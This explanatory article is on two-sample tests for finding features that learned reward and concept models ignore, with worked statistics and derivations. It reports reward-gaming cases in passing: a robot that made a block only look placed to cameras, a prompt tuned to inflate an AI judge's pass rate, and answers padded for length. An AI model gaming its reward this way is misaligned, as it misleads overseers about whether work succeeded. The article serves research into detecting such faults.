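# Two-sample tests for finding features that a learned reward or concept model ignores

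## Learned concepts, ignored features and the idea of comparing samples

Many machine-learning models learn human concepts and preferences from examples, such as which photographs show a cat, which movements complete a robot's task, or which chatbot answers users prefer. Such a model can fit its examples well and still ignore a feature that people care about. A two-sample test is one way to look for ignored features. It compares a sample of items that the model rates highly with a sample of real items that people made or approved, and checks whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

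A comment on *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, gives a small example of the problem, which the commenter had heard from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Finn's group demonstrated a task (putting a block into a slot, as the commenter recalls), trained a model to recognise success, and then trained the robot to do what the model would recognise as success. The robot placed the block where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot, though it was actually far away. The group apparently fixed this by also giving the model the positions of the robot's joints.

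Camera images of the robot's attempts might have looked much like images of the demonstrations, but measuring the distance from block to slot would have separated the two groups at once. The result of a comparison therefore depends on the representation, which is the form in which items are given to the test, such as pixels, text embeddings (lists of numbers that encode a text's content) or a table of named features.

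### Concept models and reward models

The robot's success detector is a concept model, meaning a model trained on examples to recognise or produce instances of a category. A reward model is closely related. It learns from human judgements to score outputs, and developers use the scores to select outputs or to train another model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction to the method.

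The human judgements usually come as pairs: a person sees two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. As Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, set out, developers commonly turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

With scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made more probable, by minimising the sum of −log P over all the pairs. Here, a choice of A adds 0.31 to that sum and a choice of B adds 1.31, so if the data contain many choices of B, training will move the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other.

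The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a reward model can miss a feature that is always the same in both answers. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features. If the two answers in every training pair are equally polite, politeness cancels out of every difference, and the data can't determine its weight. Large neural networks are not weighted sums, but they also get no evidence about a feature from pairs in which it never varies.

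A learned reward can also miss a feature because the person teaching the robot wasn't paying attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask (2026)* deals with robots that infer a reward from human demonstrations. Its model of the demonstrator gives each feature its own reliability, which is high when the person was attending to that feature and low otherwise. For example, someone who thinks only about spills while showing a robot how to carry a cup reveals little about how close the cup should come to a laptop.

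### Ignored and over-relied features

An ignored feature is a property that affects whether people count an item as good but not the learned model's score. An over-relied feature is a property that raises the score by more than people's judgements warrant. Suppose people judge answers by accuracy and clarity, but a reward model has learned to score them by clarity and length. The model ignores accuracy and over-relies on length.

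Srivastava and colleagues similarly distinguish causal attributes of an answer, such as factuality and relevance, from spurious ones, such as length and formatting. In their framework, the true reward depends only on the causal attributes, and the spurious ones just correlate with good answers in the training data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF (2026)* also gives length and style as examples of spurious factors, and most work on faulty reward models focuses on over-reliance on such factors.

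Research on image classifiers described both faults earlier. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that deep networks react too strongly to changes that are irrelevant to the task and also fail to react to many relevant ones. Fixing one fault can leave the other in place: according to *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), classifiers made robust to small irrelevant changes still had high error rates on altered images when measured against human labels.

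How fully a reward model appears to ignore a feature depends on how the input is changed. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) took mathematics reward models trained on labels of right and wrong rather than on pairs, and deleted the problem from the input so that only the solution remained. The scores hardly moved. When one of these models picked the best of 16 candidate solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the problem and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% when no reward model was used. The scores changed a great deal, however, when Xu and colleagues kept the problem but replaced its numbers with random ones. The scores are therefore sensitive to a contradiction between problem and solution, even though they hardly depend on whether the problem is present.

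### Why optimisation widens the gap

An ignored feature may do little harm while a model only rates items that people produce in the ordinary way. The danger grows once something searches for items with high scores. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short comment on the website Edge.org. He considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. *Edge instantiation* gives the example of a system that maximises the number of smiling faces. The best solution makes each face as small as possible, because small faces leave room for more.

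*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves for a simple model that the extremes come from trade-offs. In the model, people want more of each of L attributes, a shared limit on resources stops them from having everything, and an artificial agent's objective includes fewer than L of the attributes. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute, use the freed resources to increase an included one and score higher, so the state would not be final.

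Their illustration is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. If each value starts at 5 and none can fall below 0, maximizing an objective that counts only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the other two to 0. The objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total of all four, which the designers care about, falls from 20 to 14.1.

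Without a trade-off, an ignored feature may stay at its initial level. *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that turn questions into database queries. The reward is a fixed rule rather than a learned model, and it equals 1 when the query returns the right result. A query that counts female students, for example, may join a table of courses it does not need without changing the count or the reward. In a simulation where such needless joins never changed the result, their rate was 0.20 at the start and still 0.20 after 2,000 training steps, while errors that usually did change the result fell from 0.30 to 0.004. The accompanying proof allows the rate of an ignored error to change only if the error is correlated with something the reward does detect.

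A feature that the model ignores may take extreme values in the model's samples, or it may keep the frequency it had in the base distribution, the pool of candidate items before the model selects among them. In the second case the samples look ordinary, and a tester can find the fault only by comparing them with items that people approved, so looking for extreme values is not enough.

Russell's argument seems to lose its force when the objective aims at an ordinary value, such as producing exactly 15 widgets. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that the expected value of the penalty (v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets produced, includes the variance of v, so the system still gains by pushing the variance to an unusually low level.

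The other qualification comes from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), which takes up a criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only objectives that leave attributes out. It finds conditions under which an objective that depends on every attribute still leads to catastrophe. In a separate example from the paper, an agent controls two railway switches. It agrees with people about three of the four settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, which causes a crash. The agent takes both switches into account but gets one combination wrong, and a search for ignored features could easily miss that error.

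### Conservative concepts

In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, turned Russell's worry into a research problem. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, they asked how to train a classifier whose concepts leave out highly atypical examples and edge cases. They imagined showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then telling it to make screwdrivers. People would want a fairly average screwdriver, but the system might make extremely tiny ones because they are cheaper and easier to produce.

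Neither the simplest nor the narrowest concept that fits the examples works. The simplest may well include the tiny screwdrivers. The narrowest covers only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set, and the system cannot copy any of them to the precision of the scan, so nothing it could make would count as a screwdriver.

Arbital makes the same point with numbers. Suppose that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is simple but includes numbers in the billions. A list of the four members is as narrow as possible but admits nothing new. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" lies between these two and is the sort of concept the research was meant to find. The stakes are clearer with food. After seeing 20 good burritos, a system should make a 21st much like them, without anyone needing to include a poisoned burrito among the negative examples.

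MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced the agenda, describes a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked. A conservative concept of food excludes the cat, because the robot does less harm by counting too few things as food than too many.

Choosing the narrowest concept becomes workable if we first restrict which concepts are allowed. If only unbroken ranges of numbers are allowed, the narrowest range containing the four positive examples is 3 to 19, which also includes other numbers. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents (2025)* takes this approach in a setting where false positives are unacceptable. The difficulty is then choosing the family of allowed concepts, and no family is obviously right for screwdrivers or chatbot answers.

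Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that the problem needed separate work. In a reply on the Arbital page, he argued that if one has a process that can really determine whether something is a burrito, a capable learner will pick up "definitely a burrito" by itself, because making definite burritos earns the most reward. He felt hopeless about the case where the learner must extend the concept correctly from past examples alone. A reward model fitted once to a fixed set of judgements and then optimised against is much closer to this second case.

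Taylor and colleagues conceded that they could not yet say what counts as a reasonable conservative concept. A comparison of samples gets by without a definition. It takes the model as it is and checks whether the things it rates highly resemble the things people approved. (Taylor and colleagues also discuss such a comparison as a training method, and doubt that it would work for complex tasks.)

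### The vocabulary of hypothesis testing

Two groups of items differ even when they come from the same source, so the tester needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to be due to chance. Suppose the tester has four real screwdrivers, kept out of the model's training data, and four that the model rates highly. Each highly rated screwdriver is shorter than every real one.

The null hypothesis is that both groups come from the same distribution. If it is true, the labels "real" and "model" are arbitrary, and any four of the eight screwdrivers were equally likely to be labelled "model". There are 70 ways to choose four from eight, and only two separate the lengths completely (the four shortest or the four longest). The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here it is 2/70, or about 0.03. The tester rejects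 the null hypothesis if the p-value is no higher than the significance level, a threshold fixed in advance and often set at 0.05.

The test may reject the null hypothesis when the distributions are the same, which sends people looking for a fault that does not exist. The significance level caps how often this happens. The test may also fail to reject when the distributions differ, and then a faulty model passes. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size. With three screwdrivers in each group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so this test can never produce a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10. At a significance level of 0.05, its power is zero however tiny the model's screwdrivers are, so a result of "no significant difference" would not be evidence that the distributions are the same.

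The p-value also doesn't measure how large the difference is. The example's p-value of 0.03 could come from screwdrivers that are a millimetre too short or ten centimetres too short. An effect size, such as the difference in average length, measures this, preferably with a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Misunderstandings of these statistics are common, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to them. One of the most common is to read the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* finds that readers make fewer mistakes with estimates and intervals than with significance tests alone, although many still overstate what an interval guarantees.

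Effect sizes matter even more in this use, because model samples nearly always differ from real examples in something harmless, such as punctuation or file format. With enough data, a good test will detect the difference.

### The steps of the check

1. Decide what the model should have learned, and collect positive examples: real instances that people made or approved, none of them from the model's training data.
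2. Choose the base distribution and draw model samples from it, that is, items that the model rates highly.
3. Choose the representation. It has to contain the features that might matter, as the distance from block to slot did for the robot.
4. Choose the test. A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart and checks whether it beats chance on held-out items. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities within and between the groups.
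5. Fix the significance level and the smallest difference worth finding, and work out how many items the test needs to have good power against it.
6. Run the test, and report the effect size along with the p-value.
7. If the groups differ, describe the difference in terms that people can read, such as "the model's answers cite fewer sources".
8. Build counterfactual pairs, two versions of an item that differ as nearly as possible in that one feature, and see whether the model's score changes and whether people's judgement does. If people's judgement changes and the score does not, the model ignores the feature. If the score rises by more than people's judgement warrants, the model over-relies on it.

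## Drawing the two samples, and what their difference measures

The items a model "rates highly" can be anything from the top-rated half of a pool to the single highest-rated item a search can find. The choice affects which faults the test can detect and whether the difference between the samples measures anything definite.

Suppose people care about only two features of a chatbot's answers, clarity and the presence of a warning that the user needs, and value them equally. In the base distribution, each feature appears in half of the answers, independently of the other. The reward model gives ln 4 points (about 1.39) for clarity and nothing for a warning.

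### Ways to draw model samples

If a concept model can generate items, such as new photographs of cats, these can serve as the model samples. Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) found in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* that statistical classifiers can reliably tell language model output from real text when the language model's training data is available. They reached the same conclusion, more guardedly, for cases where it is not.

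A reward model only gives scores, so the tester needs candidates from elsewhere. One method is to reweight the base distribution:

q(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here p₀(x) is the probability of item x in the base, r(x) is its score, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large temperature β leaves the base almost unchanged, while a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring items. In the example with β = 1, a clear answer has a weight of 4 and an unclear one a weight of 1, so 80% of the model samples are clear.

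*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes two ways to draw from this distribution. The tester can draw N candidates and pick one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), a method that becomes exact as N grows. The tester can also use rejection sampling, which is exact. If no score exceeds r_max, the tester accepts each candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). In the example, the tester keeps every clear answer and a quarter of the unclear ones. Rejection sampling becomes slow when high scores are rare, because the tester rejects nearly every candidate.

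Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores are continuous, the kept candidate has density n · p₀(x) · F(r(x))^(n−1), where F(r) is the share of base items that score below r. Dai and Du point out that this is also a reweighting, with log F in place of the score and a temperature of 1/(n − 1), so it depends only on how the scores rank the items. The resulting distribution stays fairly close to the base. Its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the base, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.6 for n = 100.

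Developers often train a policy (here, the language model that writes the answers) to maximise its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. The exact optimum is again p₀ · exp(r/β)/Z, with the starting model as p₀, but real training can produce a different policy. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learned a reward from demonstrations, then trained a small language model on it with the reward held fixed. Despite a KL penalty, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 532 in the demonstrations, because the reward had positive weights on length.

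Training also moves a policy's answers away from those the reward model was fitted to. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed that a reward model fitted to the starting model's answers is generally not the best approximation of people's judgements on the policy's later answers, even with unlimited data. This is a reason to test the policy's own samples, since users will see those.

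The last method is to search for the highest score by editing an item or the prompt that produces it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Search is good at exposing such flaws, but it returns a few similar items rather than independent draws from a distribution, so the usual p-values don't apply.

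How much these methods shift an ignored feature depends on its relationship to the features the model scores. In the last column of the table, warnings tend to make answers less clear. They appear in 20% of clear answers and 80% of unclear ones, which is still 50% overall.

| Sampling method | Clear answers | Warnings, if independent of clarity | Warnings, if they conflict with clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
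| Base distribution | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reweighting, β = 1 | 80% | 50% | 32% |
| Reweighting, β = 0.5 | 94% | 50% | 24% |
| Best of 4 | 94% | 50% | 24% |
| Best of 16 | almost 100% | 50% | 20% |

Selection does not change the share of warnings when the features are independent, but when they conflict, stronger selection lowers that share until it matches the share among clear answers.

Weak selection is sometimes enough to expose a fault. Wahi calculated exact results for a generator with five possible outputs, whose true quality averages 0.31. In one version, the scorer overrates two rare outputs. Best-of-n sampling first raises the average quality to 0.68, at n = 8, then lowers it towards 0.10 as the highest-scoring output, which makes up 0.5% of the base distribution, comes to dominate the selected samples. In the other version, the scorer overrates the most common output, and average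 quality falls from the start. Weak selection would reveal this second fault but could easily miss the first. It is therefore worth drawing samples at several selection strengths, including one at least as strong as the optimisation that will be run against the model in use.

### The log ratio gives the reward error

Suppose that people's judgements also come down to a score, r∗(x), and that the positive examples follow the same kind of distribution as the reweighted model samples:

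positive examples: p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r∗(x)/β) / Z∗

model samples: q(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Dividing the first by the second removes p₀, and taking logarithms gives

log[p(x)/q(x)] = (r∗(x) − r(x))/β + log(Z/Z∗).

The last term is the same for every item, so the log ratio is the reward model's error on x divided by β, plus a constant. Items that the model undervalues compared with other items are therefore relatively more common among the positive examples.

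The tester doesn't know p or q, but a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart can estimate p/q. *DiVeR* (2026), a paper on robot control, includes a short proof. Let f be the classifier's probability that x is a positive example. With equally large samples, the average loss on x is proportional to −p log f − q log(1 − f). This is smallest when p/f = q/(1 − f), which gives f = p/(p + q). The classifier's logit, log[f/(1 − f)], then equals log(p/q). Unequal sample sizes only add a constant to the logit. Giving some items extra weight in the loss distorts it more, so *DiVeR* treats its own weighted classifier as a way to rank candidates rather than as an estimate of the ratio.

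In the example, people's score adds ln 4 for each feature an answer has. With β = 1, 80% of the positive examples are clear and 80% carry a warning. Of the model samples, 80% are clear and 50% carry a warning. Clarity is equally common in both samples, so it cancels out of the logit. The logit is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for an answer with a warning and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for one without. The difference is ln 1.6 − ln 0.4 = ln 4, the weight that the reward model should have given to warnings. For any other β, the tester multiplies the difference by β to get this weight.

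Adding β times the logit to the learned score would therefore repair that score. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) did something similar with image generators in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*. They trained a classifier to separate real images from generated ones and used its logit as a reward for further training. For one generator, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images fell from 9.38 to 2.62, so the ratio estimated by an imperfect classifier evidently contained information about the generator's faults. They also warn that a classifier may rely on artefacts unrelated to the properties of interest. Their classifier used a representation from a pretrained network, which limits the correction to differences that the representation contains.

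### The link to inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour. Its maximum-entropy form assumes that a demonstration's probability is proportional to exp(−c), where c is its cost, or negative reward. The demonstrator can therefore make mistakes, but demonstrations become exponentially less likely as their cost rises.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proved in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that one algorithm for this problem is equivalent to a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce items that a classifier, the discriminator, cannot tell from real data. An ordinary discriminator has to learn p/(p + q), where p is the density of the real data and q is the generator's density, so the best discriminator changes whenever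 the generator does. Finn and colleagues replace p with exp(−c)/Z and insert the generator's known density for q, which leaves only c and Z to learn. The discriminator is then best when exp(−c)/Z equals the real distribution, whatever the generator does. They note that with an ordinary discriminator, the cost c stays implicit and cannot be recovered.

Testing a reward model is easier in this respect because the tester already knows r. Adding r/β to the logit gives r∗/β up to a constant, without calculating q. The check amounts to one step of inverse reinforcement learning that starts from the learned reward. Other methods build a reward from scratch in a similar way. Wiliński and colleagues use the log of a classifier's output over eight features, and *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) estimates the ratio between the answers people chose and those of a reference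 model.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that a score can represent people's judgements. No such score exists if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce people's preferences, the best-fitting scores depend on the distribution that supplied the answers. There is then no single reward error to measure, because the error also depends on that distribution.

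The exponential form is also an assumption about how people choose. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) gives it some support. In the paper's model, a person sees K candidates from the base and picks each with probability proportional to exp(r∗). As K grows, the distribution of picks approaches the exponential form with β = 1. When K is small, the picks differ less from the base. If people valued only warnings, 65% of picks from pairs would carry one, compared with 78% of picks from sets of ten and 80% in the limit. So if the positive examples were picks from pairs, a correct reward model, sampled by reweighting, would seem to over-rely on warnings.

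Both samples also need the same temperature. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that an expert with a different temperature behaves as if the reward had a different scale. Suppose people select at β = 0.5 and the tester draws at β = 1. Even if the reward model is perfect, the log ratio is r/0.5 − r = r, plus a constant, and 94% of the positive examples are clear, compared with 80% of the model samples. The tester can set aside some positive examples and choose the β that gives the model samples the same average score as those examples. If the reward is right except for its scale, matching the averages makes the two distributions equal.

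Comparing items that have the same score avoids much of this problem. Any method that selects by score alone gives q(x) = p₀(x) · g(r(x)) for some function g, and the factor g(r(x)) is the same for two items with equal r. The difference between their logits then equals the difference in r∗/β, where β is now the temperature of people's own selection. If the tester in the example used best-of-4 sampling, 94% of the model samples would be clear, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that the model over-relies on clarity, but the logit gap for warnings would still be ln 4.

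The most serious problem is a difference between the two base distributions. If the positive examples come from a base p₁ and the model samples from p₀, the log ratio gains the term log[p₁(x)/p₀(x)], and the two samples alone are not enough to separate this term from the reward error. Suppose that users don't care about warnings, but the experts who write the approved answers include one 80% of the time out of habit. Warnings then appear in 80% of the positive examples and 50% of the model's samples, as in the original example, even though the reward model has no fault. Conversely, if users do value warnings but only 20% of the experts' drafts have them, selection raises the share to 50%. The two samples then match, and the test passes a model that ignores warnings.

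Wiliński and colleagues' results suggest how large this effect can be. They had GPT-5.1 write demonstrations for particular audiences and trained classifiers to separate these from answers by another model, GPT-OSS-20B. On held-out data, the classifiers scored a random demonstration above a random GPT-OSS-20B answer with probability 0.875 (this probability is called the AUC, and chance is 0.5). The AUC was only 0.676 when GPT-5.1 wrote both samples and just its instructions differed, so much of the original separation apparently came from which model wrote the answers.

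The simplest remedy is to have people approve items from the same pool that the reward model selects from. If that is impossible, the tester can estimate log(p₁/p₀) from unselected items of both kinds and subtract it. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) applies a related correction to sound settings. A setting may be common among users' choices only because the system offered it often, so the method divides the density of the chosen settings by the density of all settings offered.

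The base must also contain the items that matter. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) calls this coverage, meaning the base gives enough probability to high-reward answers. If the base contains no tiny screwdrivers, neither reweighting nor best-of-n sampling can produce one. The reward model may then pass the test and still score tiny screwdrivers above others once an optimiser can make them.

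### When features go together

When two features tend to occur together, one that the model sees can stand in for one that it ignores.

Suppose that 80% of clear answers in the base carry a warning, but only 20% of unclear ones do. Half of the base answers are still clear and half still carry a warning, and people still value each feature at ln 4, or 1.39. Among the positive examples, 89% are now clear and 89% carry a warning. If a reward model includes only clarity and is fitted so that its samples contain the right share of clear answers, its weight on clarity is ln 8.5, or 2.14. (Fitting it to choices between pairs of base answers would give 1.98.) The weight is higher than 1.39 because it also substitutes for the missing weight on warnings.

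Of the model samples, 89% are clear and 74% carry a warning. The gap in warnings has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 16, so it is harder to detect. There is no gap in clarity, even though the model now gives it too much weight. A tester who compares the features one at a time would conclude that the model weights clarity correctly and would underestimate how far it underweights warnings.

An ideal classifier that uses both features together gets both weights right. Among equally clear answers, its logit is higher by ln 4 for those with a warning. Among answers with a warning, its logit is lower by 0.75 for the clear ones, which is the excess weight on clarity. But the base has to contain some answers with each combination of features. If every clear answer had a warning and no unclear one did, the model samples would match the positive examples perfectly. Ignoring warnings would then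 do no harm until a new chatbot began to write clear answers without them.

### Held-out positives and matched prompts

The positive examples must not come from the model's training data. Suppose a generative model has memorised its 10,000 training examples of screwdrivers and can only copy them. Comparing its samples with the training set would reveal no problem because they match, but comparing them with new screwdrivers could show how little of the category the model covers.

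Reward models have the same problem in a less obvious form. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning adjusts the weights until each feature has the same average in the demonstrations as in the model's distribution, as Dai and Du explain. On those demonstrations, the averages agree by construction, even if the model has fitted accidents of the sample. New positive examples make the comparison a real test. (The ignored features do not enter this fit, so they may still differ on the training data.)

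Prompts matter because Z depends on them. For a prompt s, the log ratio for an answer y is

(r∗(s, y) − r(s, y))/β + log[Z(s)/Z∗(s)].

The second term is constant only among answers to the same prompt. If the two samples use different prompts, the log ratio also contains the difference in how often each prompt appears. For example, approved answers to medical questions would differ from model answers to cooking questions in their warnings, whatever the reward model had learned.

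The tester should therefore collect an approved answer and a model answer to each prompt, and read the logit as a comparison between answers to the same prompt. The tester should also keep all the answers to a prompt on the same side of the split between training and evaluation data. Otherwise, the classifier may recognise a prompt's subject matter instead of a general difference between approved and model answers. Wiliński and colleagues split their data by prompt and held out 20%.

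### Bits of unnaturalness

MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an earlier measure of distance from natural examples in her 2015 post *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. In her example, a system learns from human-made burritos a distribution over burritos, described down to the arrangement of their atoms. It then makes its own with a machine that can build only some possible burritos. If all the burritos the machine can build are dangerous, the most natural of them is still dangerous.

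Let f be the distribution of the burritos that the system makes. Its bits of unnaturalness are

k = log₂ of the largest value of f(x)/b(x) over all burritos x.

If f is b restricted to the burritos the machine can build, k equals −log₂ of the probability that a burrito drawn from b is one of them. If that probability is one in a million, k is about 20 bits.

The measure comes with a guarantee. No burrito is more than 2^k times as likely under f as under b, so for any cost that is never negative,

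average cost under f ≤ 2^k × average cost under b.

In the chatbot example with independent features, the ratio of frequency in the model's samples to frequency in the positive examples is largest for answers without a warning, at 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, or about 1.3 bits. The average penalty for the model's answers can therefore be at most 2.5 times the average for the positive examples. If the only penalty is one unit for each missing warning, the averages are 0.5 and 0.2, so their ratio reaches this limit.

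Taylor's post also lists several problems. Any new way of making burritos produces some that the old methods were unlikely to produce, so a strict limit on k would rule out harmless new methods. The guarantee is weak when natural burritos already have a high expected cost. Making one burrito might change history, for better or worse, and a single bit is enough to remove all the burritos with good effects. The bits also add up over repeated draws. At 1.3 bits per answer, 100 independent answers total about 130 bits, which makes the guarantee for the whole batch practically worthless.

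Biased examples can make the measure misleading. In *the radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, a reply from 2017, all the example burritos contain extra carbon-14 from a burst of cosmic radiation. Once the radiation has faded, ordinary burritos no longer match the examples, but burritos full of nanomachines that filter out some of the ordinary carbon do, especially if scraps of tin foil in the examples have taught the system that some metal is acceptable. This is the problem of mismatched bases again, since the examples differ from anything the system can now make for reasons unrelated to what people want.

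A two-sample test can't provide Taylor's guarantee, because k depends on the single largest ratio. A thousand model samples may be enough to estimate well how common warnings are, but they will probably not include an item that occurs once in a million draws, and that item may have the largest ratio.

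## Testing with a classifier

If a classifier can tell approved answers from model answers in examples it has never seen, the two groups must differ. Statisticians have used this idea since at least 2003, and later work mostly builds on the version in Lopez-Paz and Oquab's *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016).

### The procedure

Suppose the tester in the chatbot example has 200 approved answers and 200 model answers.

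1. Label each approved answer 1 and each model answer 0.
2. Shuffle the 400 answers and split them into a training set and a test set, for example 200 each.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to estimate the probability that an answer is an approved one.
4. For each answer in the test set, guess "approved" if this probability is above one half and "model" otherwise. The test statistic is the accuracy, the share of right guesses.
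5. Compare the accuracy with chance to get a p-value.

If both groups come from the same distribution, nothing the classifier has learned helps with new answers, so each guess has a 1/2 chance of being right. The number of right guesses among n test items then follows a binomial distribution, and the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With n = 200, the standard deviation is 0.035, so at a significance level of 0.05 the tester rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same if accuracy is above 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.035, or 55.8%. This approximation requires 112 right guesses, but the exact binomial test requires 113, because 112 or more would occur by chance with probability 0.052.

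In the example, only warnings separate the two groups, so the best rule is to guess "approved" whenever there is one. It is right about the 80% of approved answers that carry a warning and the 50% of model answers that don't, which makes 65% overall. No classifier can do better on average, because the two groups overlap so much. But the test has to distinguish two groups, not individual answers, and for this 65% is plenty. It means 130 right guesses out of 200, with a p-value of about 0.00001. (A classifier trained on only 200 answers may not reach 65%, particularly if it has to discover for itself that warnings matter.)

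### Permuting the labels

Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) note in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* that the normal approximation has no guarantee for samples of a fixed size. A permutation test does have this guarantee. The tester keeps the classifier and its guesses, reshuffles the labels of the test items many times and recalculates the accuracy each time. If T of B reshuffles give an accuracy at least as high as the original, the p-value is (T + 1)/(B + 1). Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) note in *AutoML Two-Sample Test* that this takes very little computation because the classifier doesn't need retraining.

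A permutation test can also detect differences that the binomial calculation misses. Suppose 8% of the model answers contain an odd phrase that never occurs in approved answers, and the groups are otherwise identical. In a test set with 100 answers of each kind, the classifier flags the eight model answers with the phrase and guesses "approved" for the rest, so it is right 108 times out of 200. The binomial p-value for this 54% accuracy is 0.14. The permutation p-value is only about 0.003, which is the probability that all eight flagged answers would fall in the model group if the labels were assigned at random. The p-values differ because the binomial calculation allows for chance variation in all 200 guesses. With exactly 100 answers of each kind, guessing "approved" every time is always right 100 times, so only the eight flagged answers can change the accuracy.

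The tester can also reshuffle the labels of all the data and train a new classifier each time. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) preferred this method. They argued that reshuffling only the test labels checks whether this particular classifier beats chance, while retraining checks whether any classifier can be learned that does. Kim and colleagues showed that both methods keep the rate of false alarms at or below the significance level. They add that retraining may give more power but takes much more computation.

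Accuracy needs a different definition when the groups differ in size. If the test set has 300 model answers and 100 approved ones, a classifier that always guesses "model" is right 75% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore average the error rates of the two groups, which puts chance at 50% whatever the group sizes. Unequal groups are common here because model samples are easier to get than approved examples. *From Imbalance to Evidence* (2026) covers classifier tests for samples of very different sizes.

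### Dividing the data between training and testing

The classifier can't learn from items held out for the test set. The test's power depends on the classifier's margin, meaning its accuracy above 50%, multiplied by the square root of the number of test items. Halving the test set is therefore worthwhile if the extra training data raises the margin by more than about 40%, for example from 5 percentage points to just over 7. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a flexible classifier finds more complicated patterns than a simple one but needs more training data, which leaves fewer items for the test. An even split is the usual default, and Kübler and colleagues recommend it, though they concede that it is generally not the best split.

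Cross-fitting uses more of the data than a single train-test split. The tester divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a classifier on four of them and scores the fifth, then rotates until every item has a score from a classifier that never saw it. All the data count towards the test, and each classifier trains on 80% of them. However, the scores are no longer independent, because an item that one classifier scores helps to train the other four. The binomial p-value doesn't account for this dependence.

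Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, proved that a normal approximation works for a cross-fitted rank statistic under certain conditions. The main condition is stability, meaning that replacing one of the n training items must change the classifier's output by less than roughly 1/√n. When a method averages over the data, its output typically changes by about 1/n, which easily meets the condition. A large network fine-tuned on a few hundred answers may not meet it. In that case, the safe course is to permute the labels repeatedly and rerun the whole cross-fitting procedure each time.

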